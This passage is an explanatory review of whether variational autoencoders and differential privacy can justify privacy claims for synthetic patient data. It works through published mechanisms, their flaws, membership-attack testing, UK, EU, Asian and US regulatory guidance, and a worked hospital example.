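In 2022 Weggenmann and colleagues proposed a VAE that removes both problems. Its encoder squeezes all means into a bounded region and uses one spread, fixed in advance, for every record. For any two records x and x′ and any set S of codes, it then satisfies

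P[code of x ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[code of x′ ∈ S] + δ

This is local differential privacy. It compares any two people's records, however different, whereas the definition in the first section compares two tables that differ in one person's record. Each person could run the encoder on their own computer and send only the noisy code. The guarantee holds whatever the recipient does with the code, including decoding it into a readable record, because no calculation can extract more about the person than the code contains.

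### How much noise this takes

Bernau and colleagues tested a version of this mechanism that keeps each mean between −3 and 3. In a code with ten dimensions, the two farthest means differ by 6 in every dimension, so the sensitivity is

Δ = √(10 × 6²) = 6√10 ≈ 19

The classical formula for the spread that the Gaussian mechanism needs is

σ = Δ × √( 2 ln(1.25 / δ) ) / ε

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this formula gives a spread of about 92, but an exact calculation shows that about 71 is enough.

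An ordinary VAE's spread is at most about 1, because the KL penalty is lowest at a spread of 1 and reconstruction error falls as the noise shrinks. This table shows what different fixed spreads would achieve for the ten-dimensional code. The last column is the chance of correctly guessing which of the two farthest-apart records produced a code.

| Spread for every record | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Chance of a correct guess |
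|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 260 | almost 100% |
| 10 | about 9 | 83% |
| 71 | 1 | 55% |

The encoder noise in an ordinary VAE is far too small for a meaningful guarantee, even if the encoder's means were bounded and its spreads were all equal.

When the encoder's noise has a spread of 71, a code carries at most about 0.01 nats of information about the record. Its rate, measured against the standard Gaussian prior, is still about 25,000 nats, nearly all of which comes from the mismatch between the widely scattered codes and the prior. Someone who judged privacy by the rate would therefore reject this encoder and prefer one that memorises.

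A code this noisy is nearly useless for describing one patient, but the average of many codes can still be informative. With 10,000 patients, the noise in the average has a spread of about 0.7 in each dimension. With the 521 patients of the anaesthesia study, the spread is about 3.1, which is more than half the width of the permitted range.

If the encoder keeps the whole list of means within a ball of radius 3, instead of limiting each mean separately, two records' means are at most 6 apart. The required spread at ε = 1 then falls from 71 to about 22, and stays there however many dimensions the code has. But a fixed ball leaves less room for each dimension as the number of dimensions grows.

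Long codes need much more noise when each number has its own limit. Igamberdiev and Habernal (2023), in *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy*, added noise to the codes of a language model that rewrites documents. If every number lies between −C and C, the sensitivity is 2C√n for a code of n numbers. Their model needs 15,360 numbers for a text of just 20 tokens (words or parts of words). They could remove about 75% of the numbers for each token without harming the rewriting too much, which halves the required noise. Even so, they tested values of ε from 10 to 2,500. They attribute the heavy noise to the definition of local differential privacy, which requires any two texts to be hard to tell apart, however different they are.

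### Small mistakes that void the guarantee

The proof depends on using the correct sensitivity. Habernal (2021), in *When differential privacy meets NLP*, found an error in ADePT, an autoencoder from Amazon's Alexa team that rewrites sentences by adding noise to their codes. ADePT limits each code's straight-line length to C, then adds Laplace noise. For this noise, sensitivity must be measured by summing the absolute differences across all dimensions, but ADePT's developers took it to be 2C.

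A two-dimensional example shows the mistake. The codes (2C/3, 2C/3) and (−2C/3, −2C/3) each have a length of about 0.94C, which is within the limit. They differ by 4C/3 in each dimension, so their total difference is 8C/3, more than the supposed maximum of 2C. In n dimensions, the true sensitivity is 2C√n. ADePT does not report how many dimensions its codes have, but for a typical 32 to 1,024 dimensions, the true sensitivity would be about 6 to 32 times the one it used, and a claimed ε of 1 would really be about 6 to 32. When Habernal simulated 10,000 random codes with 32 dimensions, almost every pair was farther apart than the proof allowed.

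The classical formula for Gaussian noise causes a similar error when used outside its range. Igamberdiev and Habernal point out that it is valid only for ε below 1. For the ten-dimensional code with a spread of 1, it gives an ε of 92, but the true value is about 260.

Bernau and colleagues' version has a different weakness. It sets a minimum for the spread but no maximum, so the spread can still differ between records and reveal which one was encoded. Suppose two records have the same ten means, but one has a spread of 71 and the other 142. The second record's code lands more than 355 units from the means 79% of the time, and the first record's only 0.5% of the time. The ratio is about 150, while ε = 1 allows at most 2.7, so adding more noise to one record has made the pair easier to tell apart. The guarantee requires the same spread for every record, or at least a proof that accounts for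 the differences.

On face photographs, the classifier trained on the mechanism's output did better as the noise increased. Bernau and colleagues attribute this to the model keeping the essential facial features and turning the background grey. But a very noisy code can carry almost no information about which face it came from, so the improvement is hard to explain unless information reached the output some other way, perhaps through the unequal spreads or the class labels. The mechanism had the best balance of accuracy and resistance to attack in their study, but that is not evidence that its stated ε was correct.

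### The decoder's training records

A hospital could use a correct version of this mechanism to share one new patient's record. It would encode the record, add the fixed noise, and release the code or the decoder's output. The new patient has the full guarantee if both networks were trained only on other people's records.

The hospital's own training patients have no such guarantee. Training compares the decoder's output with their original records, which the noise in their codes does not alter. Even if the noise removes all information from the codes, an ordinary decoder still learns the average of each numerical column. If it learns the average age of 521 patients exactly, someone who knows 520 of the ages can calculate the last one.

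The difference can be easy to see in autoencoders for text. In *DP-Rewrite*, Igamberdiev, Arnold and Habernal (2022) built a corrected version of ADePT and trained two copies without DP, one on 4,478 enquiries about flights and the other on 13,084 commands for a voice assistant. They then had each copy rewrite the other's training sentences, adding noise to the codes at ε = 1,000.

The rewritten sentences resembled the model's training data rather than its inputs. For example, the model rewrote a question about which flights leave from Phoenix as "start playing my disney spring", when the training data contained "start playing my disney playlist". Noise in the code did not hide the training sentence because the decoder had already memorised it.

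The rewritten voice commands lost their original content when the model had been trained on flight enquiries. A classifier trained on them reached an F1 score of 0.20, compared with 0.94 when the model had been trained on the voice commands themselves. The score was just as low without any noise (0.18), so the noise did not cause the loss.

ADePT has no penalty on the rate, so it is not a VAE, and its decoder writes one word at a time, which makes memorisation easier. An ε of 1,000 also means very little noise. Igamberdiev and colleagues gave examples of copies instead of counting them, so the experiment does not show how common copying was. These details do not affect the point about guarantees, because lowering ε would better protect the sentences being rewritten but still leave the training sentences without formal protection.

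They also wanted to examine Weggenmann and colleagues' VAE, whose results they considered surprisingly good for the stated level of privacy. They could not, because its developers had not published the code and had left out key details of the experiments.

Igamberdiev and Habernal later solved the problem of the training sentences by training their autoencoder on public text unrelated to the documents they wanted to protect. A hospital could similarly train an autoencoder on a public patient dataset, pass its own patients' records through the noisy encoder, and train a generator only on the output. Each of its patients would then have the local guarantee, but the generator would have to learn from extremely noisy records.

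### A smooth decoder in place of DP training

Groß and Wunder claim a privacy guarantee for synthetic data without adding noise to the training. They rely on the randomness a VAE already has and require the decoder to be L-Lipschitz, which means that two codes a distance d apart decode to records at most L × d apart.

Their intuition is that an outlier should rarely appear in the synthetic data. The encoder can place the unusual record close to ordinary ones, where a smooth decoder cannot reproduce it, or far from the centre, where random codes from the prior hardly ever land.

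The theorem compares two models whose training tables differ in one record. Let P₁(A) and P₂(A) be the probabilities that a synthetic record from each model falls in some set A. The bound they derive is

P₁(A) ≤ P₂(A) + δ + sampling error + 2√ε × |B| / |A|

Here B is a ball of codes that contains all but δ of the prior's probability, and |A| and |B| are volumes. The encoder determines ε. Because the decoder is smooth and all records lie within a limited region, the log-probabilities of any two records given the same code differ by at most some constant C. If the encoder matches the decoder perfectly, its codes for any two records satisfy DP with ε = 2C. The rest of the proof uses this guarantee to limit how much the two trained models can differ.

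The proof rests on what Groß and Wunder call consistency:

q(z | x) × p(x) = p(x | z) × p(z)

Summing both sides over all codes z gives p(x), the record's true probability, on the left and the probability the model assigns to the record on the right. The assumption therefore implies that the model matches the true distribution of the data. If this holds for both models, they assign the same probabilities, and neither model depends on the record that differs. A model that has memorised a patient assigns too much probability to that patient's record, which violates the assumption. The theorem compares trained decoders, but its assumption rules out the leak that training can cause.

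The bound would be weak even if the assumption held. For a ten-dimensional code with δ = 0.01, L = 1 and records scaled to lie within distance 1 of the origin, the paper's formula gives an ε of about 21. The volume |B| is then about 17 million. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound excludes nothing unless |A| is larger than about 150 million. The earlier steps of the proof also appear to give |A| × |B| instead of |B| / |A|, but that does not make the bound useful. The paper's definition concerns one synthetic record, whereas an organisation normally releases thousands from the same decoder, and each may reveal a little more.

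In a small experiment, Groß and Wunder trained VAEs on 9,999 handwritten digits and one completely white image. The ordinary VAE reproduced the white image, while their VAE and a DP-trained VAE did not. Their VAE generated better digits than the DP-trained one, but the DP-trained one resisted a membership attack best. For the reported results, they encouraged smoothness with a penalty, which they acknowledge cannot strictly enforce the limit the theorem requires. They also used a different reconstruction error from the one in the proof.

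The results suggest that smoothing the decoder can hide an extreme outlier, but they do not establish DP. Groß and Wunder write that the theory "needs to be further expanded", especially the exact connection between L and the guarantee.

### A bottleneck against leaks from gradients

Hospitals that train a shared model without pooling their data usually exchange gradients, the adjustments to the model computed from each hospital's records, and an attacker can reconstruct training images from them. *PRECODE* (Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland, 2021) proposed inserting a variational bottleneck just before a classifier's final layer, so that random noise would disturb the gradients. This reduced the success rate of existing attacks to 0%, from 100% on two of the three networks. But in a later paper by the same researchers, *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning with Convolutional Variational Bottlenecks*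 (2023), an attack that ignored the gradients from the noisy layers reconstructed 85.94% of the images, compared with 96.88% for a network with no defence. Moving the bottleneck to just after the first layer cut this to 0.78%, but more than doubled the number of weights and lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 60.2%. A redesigned bottleneck avoided most of these drawbacks, though neither it nor the original comes with a proof that it protects privacy. The redesigned version's protection barely changed when the weight on the KL term varied from 0.00001 to 0.1, so where the noise entered the network mattered much more than how strongly training penalised information in the code.

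### DP training step by step

DP training adds noise to the changes in the weights, where a record can leave a lasting trace. Each step of training works like this:

1. The program picks a random batch of records and calculates a separate gradient for each one. This is a list of numbers, one for every weight, showing how to change the weights to reduce that record's loss.
2. It shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a limit C. If C is 1, a gradient of length 8 shrinks to 1 and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.
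3. It adds up the shortened gradients, then adds Gaussian noise with a spread of z × C to every number in the total. The factor z is the noise multiplier.
4. It uses the noisy total to update the weights.
5. It adds the step's privacy cost to a running account, which gives the ε for the whole training run.

Each step is a Gaussian mechanism. Adding or removing one patient changes the total by at most C, however unusual the patient is. Unusual patients tend to have the longest gradients because the model reconstructs their records badly, so the limit shortens theirs the most.

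The finished weights satisfy DP, and so does everything calculated from them, with the same ε. This includes the decoder, the encoder and any number of synthetic rows. The guarantee therefore limits what an attacker can learn even with access to the whole model.

The guarantee does not cover anything the software takes from the raw data outside these steps, such as the list of occupations or the range of hospital bills. It also does not cover settings chosen by looking at the data. For example, Bernau and colleagues follow a common rule of thumb and set C to the median length of the gradients in 100 passes of ordinary training. This uses the private records, but the privacy accounting they describe covers only the noisy training steps. The leak is probably small, but the stated ε is not strictly correct. If a patient has several records, the guarantee for the patient is weaker than the guarantee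 for a single record.

### The limit on the memorisation score

The definition of DP holds for every set of outputs, including one that contains only the record x. With δ = 0, this gives

P(x | D) ≤ e^ε × P(x | D without x)

Taking logarithms shows why no record's score can then exceed ε.

In practice, the right-hand side of the inequality also includes a small positive δ. The ordinary VAE of van den Burg and Williams gave its outlying digit a probability of about e⁻⁹⁷ even after training on it. A δ of 10⁻⁵ is far larger, so the inequality would hold whatever the score was.

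Van den Burg and Williams also suggest reducing the scores without DP by adding a broad component to the model that gives a small probability to almost any record. An unusual record would then have a low probability whether or not it was in the training data, so training on it would change little. This might reduce memorisation, but it offers no guarantee.

### What DP training costs a VAE

The noise harms training most on small tables, because the amount added to the summed gradients is the same however few patients there are. Training a decoder with 220,000 weights for 1,000 steps, using every record in each step, requires a noise multiplier of about 118 to reach ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵. With 521 patients, the average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most C, but the noise in that average has a length of more than 100 × C. With a million patients, the noise would be about 0.06 × C.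 Some of the noise cancels out over many steps, and random batches improve the ratio of gradient to noise, but small tables remain at a disadvantage.

Bernau and colleagues measured the cost on the face photographs and motion-sensor readings described earlier. They judged quality by training a classifier on the synthetic data and testing it on real data. A classifier trained on real photographs had an accuracy of 0.78 for the 20 most photographed people and 0.66 for the top 50. Without DP the attack on the VAE was perfect, with an average precision of 1, where guessing gives 0.5. With DP training, the results for the faces were:

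| Noise multiplier | ε | Average precision of the attack | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 10⁸ | at most 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | about 10⁵ | at most 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | about 350 | not stated | no better than always choosing the most common person |

At ε = 10⁵, the factor e^ε has more than 43,000 digits, so the formal guarantee is worthless. The attack still became much weaker, because clipping and noise narrowed the gap between the model's errors on training faces and on new ones. This is useful evidence of protection against one attack, similar to the evidence for dropout, but an organisation should not describe it as a DP guarantee.

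The VAE stopped working at an ε of about 350, which is still far too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee. The noise made the codes so unstable that the decoder ignored them, a failure known as posterior collapse. For the faces, the relative loss of accuracy always exceeded the relative loss of attack success, and Bernau and colleagues recommend using as little noise as possible. That is reasonable advice for resisting this attack, but it conflicts with any attempt to prove a privacy guarantee.

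Part of the problem was the small training set, which the VAE went through 1,000 times. Each pass adds to the privacy loss. Bernau and colleagues also note that DP training needed extra tuning and more computation. They could not use an existing adaptation of DP training for VAEs with their training method.

Adding noise to the photographs themselves before training did no better. The attack remained almost as successful as it was without noise until the images were already too poor to be useful.

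The motion data gave a less discouraging result. Without DP, a classifier trained on synthetic readings had an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.99 for one trained on real readings. Adding noise until ε fell to about 16 reduced accuracy only slightly. But at that level the classifier could recognise only sitting and standing, and labelled all four kinds of movement as the most common one. An ε of 16 is also a weak guarantee, since it allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of almost nine million.

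The 2026 comparison by Arroyo Galende and colleagues found the same trade-off on very small sets of images. All these results are for images or sensor readings, and many come from small training sets. They do not show how much DP training would degrade a tabular VAE trained on hundreds of thousands of patients. The calculation above suggests that the noise would do much less damage in that case.

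## What guidance and data protection law ask of a privacy claim

In the UK and the EU, a hospital can call VAE-made data anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify a patient from it. A bottleneck may help explain why the risk of identification is low, but whatever type of generator the hospital uses, it still has to show that the risk is low for the table it publishes and the people who could obtain it.

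*Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data*, a systematic review, found that studies often treated privacy as "an implicit benefit" and that only about 6% mentioned differential privacy (DP).

### Regulators in the UK, Singapore and South Korea

According to *Protecting patient privacy in tabular synthetic health data* (Pilgram, Ko and colleagues, 2025), only these three countries' privacy regulators had published specific guidelines on synthetic data by late 2025. The regulators accept that synthetic data can fall outside privacy law if the remaining risk of disclosure is very low, but none prescribes a full set of tests. All three also treat training a generator on patients' records as a use of personal data, so a hospital needs a legal basis for that step even if the output is anonymous.

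The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *Privacy-enhancing technologies* (2023) that the anonymity of synthetic data depends on whether someone can infer the original personal information from it. The ICO names three known threats: membership inference, attribute disclosure and model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model. It suggests protecting outliers by suppressing them or by using differential privacy, but warns that some projects will find no acceptable balance between privacy and usefulness. Its example is fraud detection, which needs the outliers. A hospital that wants to publish data on rare diseases has the same problem.

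The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* requires organisations to apply a "motivated intruder" test. The intruder is a reasonably competent person who uses the internet, libraries and public records, and who may question people who know the patient. The intruder could be a journalist, a stalker or an estranged partner. The organisation should check whether the intruder could single out one person's data or link it to other information. A lucky guess does not count, because the intruder needs "a degree of certainty" that the data concern one person and not another.

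In an example from the same guidance, a table from the first week of Covid-19 admissions in part of South London lists six patients by age band, hospital area and condition. Only one is in their twenties. Young patients were rare at the time, so a reader might identify that patient by connecting the row with a news report, even though the table contains no names.

The ICO's guidance has no statutory force, but it counts when someone assesses an organisation's compliance (Stevens & Bolton, *ICO and EDPB anonymisation and pseudonymisation safeguarding personal data*). The ICO consulted on draft guidance for research from August to October 2026 (ICO, *Consultation on draft guidance about anonymisation, pseudonymisation and research*, 2026). Under the draft, synthetic data made from personal data is not automatically anonymous, and the risk may vary with who gets access and how (Leiu, *ICO consults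 on draft guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation for research*, 2026). The draft also requires organisations to consider patterns between variables and whether anyone has the means or motivation to identify a person (A&O Shearman, *ICO launches consultation on draft guidance regarding anonymisation and pseudonymisation for research*, 2026).

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) wrote in its *Proposed Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* that synthetic data are "not inherently risk-free". It kept the phrase in the *Guide on Synthetic Data Generation*, and issued an updated guide in July 2026, as noted in Rahmat Lim's *IMDA and PDPC publish guides relating to generative AI, digital twin technology* (2026). The 2024 version gave examples of how to measure membership and attribute disclosure. It also used thresholds for identity disclosure from guidelines on anonymised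 data, with the caveat that risk estimates differ between anonymised and synthetic data.

Singapore's GovTech recommends two stages of testing. Quick "smoke tests" look for copies, then simulated attacks compare the training records with a control set that was not used to train the generator. GovTech warns that a small dataset, or one with many unique records, will often appear highly vulnerable in testing, however good the generator is.

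South Korea's regulator gives the most detail on thresholds. Its December 2024 guidelines include example measures of singling out, linkability and inference, a preferred threshold for one linkability measure, and a way to derive other thresholds from a level of disclosure considered acceptable. They also suggest that a panel of at least three experts decide whether the result is non-personal. In a translation by Pilgram and colleagues, fully synthetic data may be "anonymous or pseudonymous depending on the level of safety established", and pseudonymous data are still personal data. The guidelines are voluntary and are not intended to standardise metrics, according to Solicitors Journal's *Singapore's light-touch approach to PETs regulation*.

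### The EU test and the US route

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, which the UK version shares, an organisation deciding whether a person is identifiable must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used", by itself or by anyone else, taking into account cost, time and available technology. This test does not require zero risk, and it leaves room for judgement. *Toward practical anonymity* (2025), a white paper on synthetic data, finds no universal standard for when such data count as anonymous. The PHG Foundation's *Are synthetic health data 'personal data'* reports that regulators and legal commentators presume synthetic data made from real patients' records to be personal data unless someone shows that the risk of identification is remote, a burden that in practice falls on the organisation.

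A hospital that releases the decoder also has to consider whether the model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is insignificantly likely both that someone could extract data about people in the training set directly from the model and that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators decide case by case and can consider how the developer selected the data and limited overfitting, whether training used DP, how the model withstood attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction, and how well the developer documented all this.

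A VAE's β could appear in that documentation as a measure against overfitting. But raising β widened the gap between training and test error in Bozkurt and colleagues' deeper networks, so a regulator would have good reason to ask for the test results too.

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for every recipient, since their status can depend on whether the recipient has realistic means of identifying people. Two months later, the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR's definition of personal data. This approach could help a hospital that sends a table to one research group under contract, but it helps much less if the table is public, because the recipients then include patients' relatives, neighbours and employers.

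HIPAA, the US health privacy law, allows data to be de-identified in two ways. The first is to remove 18 types of identifier. The second, expert determination, requires a person with suitable statistical knowledge to conclude that the risk of identification is very small and to document the methods and results. The expert has to consider who will receive the data and what other information they could reasonably obtain. HIPAA sets no fixed numerical threshold for this risk. An expert could not rely on a bottleneck alone, because it does not account for the recipients' other information.

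### What the expert panel agreed

The regulators left the choice of metrics largely open, and Pilgram and colleagues tried to narrow it. They identified 20 experts through a privacy journal's editorial board, a conference committee and recommendations, and 13 took part. The panel first reviewed a critical analysis of existing metrics, then rated proposed recommendations from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) in three anonymous rounds between February and November 2024. Consensus meant that the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point, and agreement meant a median above 3. Ten of the eleven final statements met both conditions.

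The panel rejected similarity measures used on their own and endorsed, with conditions, tests of membership and attribute disclosure. The tests should use the columns an attacker might plausibly know. In the researchers' simulations, the estimated membership risk fell, on average, as they added columns, so assuming that the attacker knows every column may not be cautious.

A membership test must also measure the danger used to justify it. Developers often justify the test by saying that an attacker could learn that someone has HIV by finding out that they are in an HIV dataset. They then test whether the attack can tell people in the dataset from other people with HIV. Everyone in that test has HIV, so it cannot show how well the attack would reveal a stranger's HIV status.

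Many studies report an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged records that are members with the share of members that are flagged. Guessing that every candidate is a member scores 0.67 if half of them are members and 0.02 if 1% are. The panel therefore wants the score reported relative to that guess. Some researchers accept an attack that covers up to 0.2 of the distance between the guess's score and a perfect score, which would be an F1 of up to about 0.73 in the first case. The panel considered this threshold in its eleventh statement and agreed that it was uncertain.

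The panel recommends comparing how well an attack predicts the attributes of people in the training data (members) and people outside it, and also checking whether the predictions are accurate. If an attack on a yes-or-no diagnosis has an AUC of 0.9 for members and 0.6 for non-members, the leak is serious. AUCs of 0.4 and 0.1 differ by the same amount, but both are worse than guessing.

The panel's most debatable recommendation is that DP data should undergo the same tests as other data. It considers ε an inadequate measure of disclosure unless ε is close to zero. This is sensible for the large values common in practice, since the panel found government and industry using anything from 0.1 to above 18. But it understates the protection that smaller values give, because even ε = 1 strictly limits membership inference. On the blog *Ted is writing things*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines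 describes DP guarantees and attacks as complementary evidence, because DP gives an upper bound on the risk and a successful attack gives a lower bound.

The panel consisted of technical experts, with no patients or ethicists, and recommended good practices rather than particular metrics. The laboratory that coordinated the study has a spin-off that sells privacy assessments of synthetic data. None of this undermines the reasoning about baselines, which anyone can check.

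### Five claims and the evidence they need

A hospital can prove that a finished synthetic table reproduces no training record by comparing every synthetic row with every training row, as long as it states how it rounded the numbers. An argument from the information bottleneck adds nothing to this complete check. A decoder can generate new rows indefinitely, so no check can cover all its output. If none of 10,000 generated rows is a copy, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of the rows the decoder generates are copies.

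To claim "no near-copies", the hospital needs to choose a distance measure and a cut-off in advance, compare against a holdout set, and check the closest individual pairs, since a summary of the whole table can hide a few copies. The bottleneck gives a theoretical reason to expect blended rows if the decoder draws each column separately and every patient's codes overlap heavily with those of many others. The developer would have to demonstrate that overlap for each patient, since neither β nor the average rate shows it. This argument is most useful for a decoder, because nobody can inspect its future output.

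No list of failed attacks can establish that membership cannot be detected, because someone may find a better attack. Differential privacy with a small ε supports a weaker claim, that no attack can exceed a stated success rate, provided the guarantee covers the preparation of the data as well as the training. Without differential privacy, the hospital should say which attacks it ran, what the attacker knew, and how well the attacks worked on the most exposed patients. Having a bottleneck is not enough evidence, since attacks have succeeded against VAEs that had one. Chung and colleagues' results are a reason to try a larger β, but the evidence would then be the results of attacks on the retrained model.

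The claim that **"attributes cannot be inferred"** is false of almost any useful table, because general patterns help people guess. The hospital can defend the narrower claim that the table helps an attacker guess no more about its own patients than about similar people left out of the training data. The bottleneck is relevant only if the hospital shares patients' latent codes.

**"The data is anonymous in law"** is a conclusion about whether people can be identified by realistic means, so it needs both the technical results and an account of who can get the data, what they already know and why they might try to identify someone. None of the other four claims settles it. A table without near-copies can still identify someone, for example by including the occupation of the only lighthouse keeper in the area. Conversely, a successful membership attack may not make a table personal data if the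 attack requires a patient's full gene profile and no likely recipient could obtain one. The bottleneck belongs in the description of the design, alongside the tests of whether it worked.

### A hospital with 2,000 patients

Suppose a hospital in England wants to publish a synthetic version of 2,000 patients' records on its website but keep the VAE private. Twenty of the patients have diseases that occur five times or fewer in the data. Keeping the model private prevents attacks that need the encoder or decoder. But publishing a table openly is still the riskiest way to release it, and the ICO warns that retracting it afterwards is almost impossible.

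Before any training, the hospital should deal with the list of diseases. Say eight people in the region have a certain rare disease, and five of them are among the 2,000 patients. If the software copies disease names from the real table, anyone who sees that name in the synthetic table can tell that the hospital treated at least one of the eight. Someone who picks one of the eight at random has a 63% chance of picking a patient. The hospital can replace the names with broad groups from a public classification, and take the permitted range of each numerical column from outside sources.

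The hospital could also leave the 20 patients out of the training data. The VAE then cannot memorise their records, but the table loses its value for research on those diseases. Other patients also become the most unusual ones, so the hospital has to run its privacy tests after the removal.

A single holdout set is too small for those tests. If the hospital sets aside 400 patients, a 1% false positive rate is only four people, and if five patients in the data share a disease, about one of them will be in the holdout set. It is better to train many VAEs on random halves of the data, as Tucker and colleagues did, and measure each patient's exposure separately. Models trained on half the data probably leak somewhat more than the final one, so the test is more likely to overstate the risk than understate it.

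The number of test models matters because with 100, about 85 of the 2,000 patients would have an AUC above 0.6 by chance alone, while with 1,000 practically none would. The attack must also be trained on further models, but training small VAEs on a table of this size takes little compute.

The hospital should repeat the test for attackers who know different things about a patient. A neighbour might know a patient's age, sex, district and month of admission, while a colleague might also know the diagnosis. The hospital can use the same models to test whether a hidden attribute, such as a psychiatric diagnosis, becomes easier to infer when the patient's record was in the training data. If the hospital tries several attacks, it should use one set of models to choose the best attack for each patient and report that attack's result on another set, so that luck does not inflate the figures.

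If the average AUC is 0.51 but six patients score above 0.85, the hospital should not publish, even though the average looks excellent. It should find out what exposes those six, either merge more categories or remove their records, and then train and test again.

With DP training, the privacy claim would not depend on particular attacks, but 2,000 patients are too few for the decoder with 220,000 weights considered earlier. At ε = 1, the noise in the average gradient would still be about 28 times as long as the longest gradient that clipping allows. A simpler generator would work better, such as the one GovTech describes, which adds noise to counts of single columns and of pairs of columns, then generates records from the noisy counts. If the hospital divides ε = 1 equally among ten such tables of counts, each count will be off by about 10 patients on average. That error is small for a count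 of 400 patients with diabetes, but about twice the size of a count of five patients with a rare disease. Because DP protects those five patients by hiding whether they are in the data, the synthetic records cannot also be accurate about them.

Researchers who need the rare cases could instead work in a secure environment, where the ICO accepts that less stringent measures may be enough. For the public table, the hospital could report that it grouped rare diseases and that no synthetic row matches a real one. It could also report which attacks it ran and how well they did in the worst case. It should keep individual patients' scores private, since detailed test results can leak information. It can state β when describing the model, but not as a reason to call the table anonymous.

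The ICO also expects organisations to reassess the risk when new datasets appear that would make linking easier. The hospital cannot recall a public table, so before publishing it has to consider which datasets might appear later. A regional register of rare diseases, for example, would give an attacker a short list of candidates.
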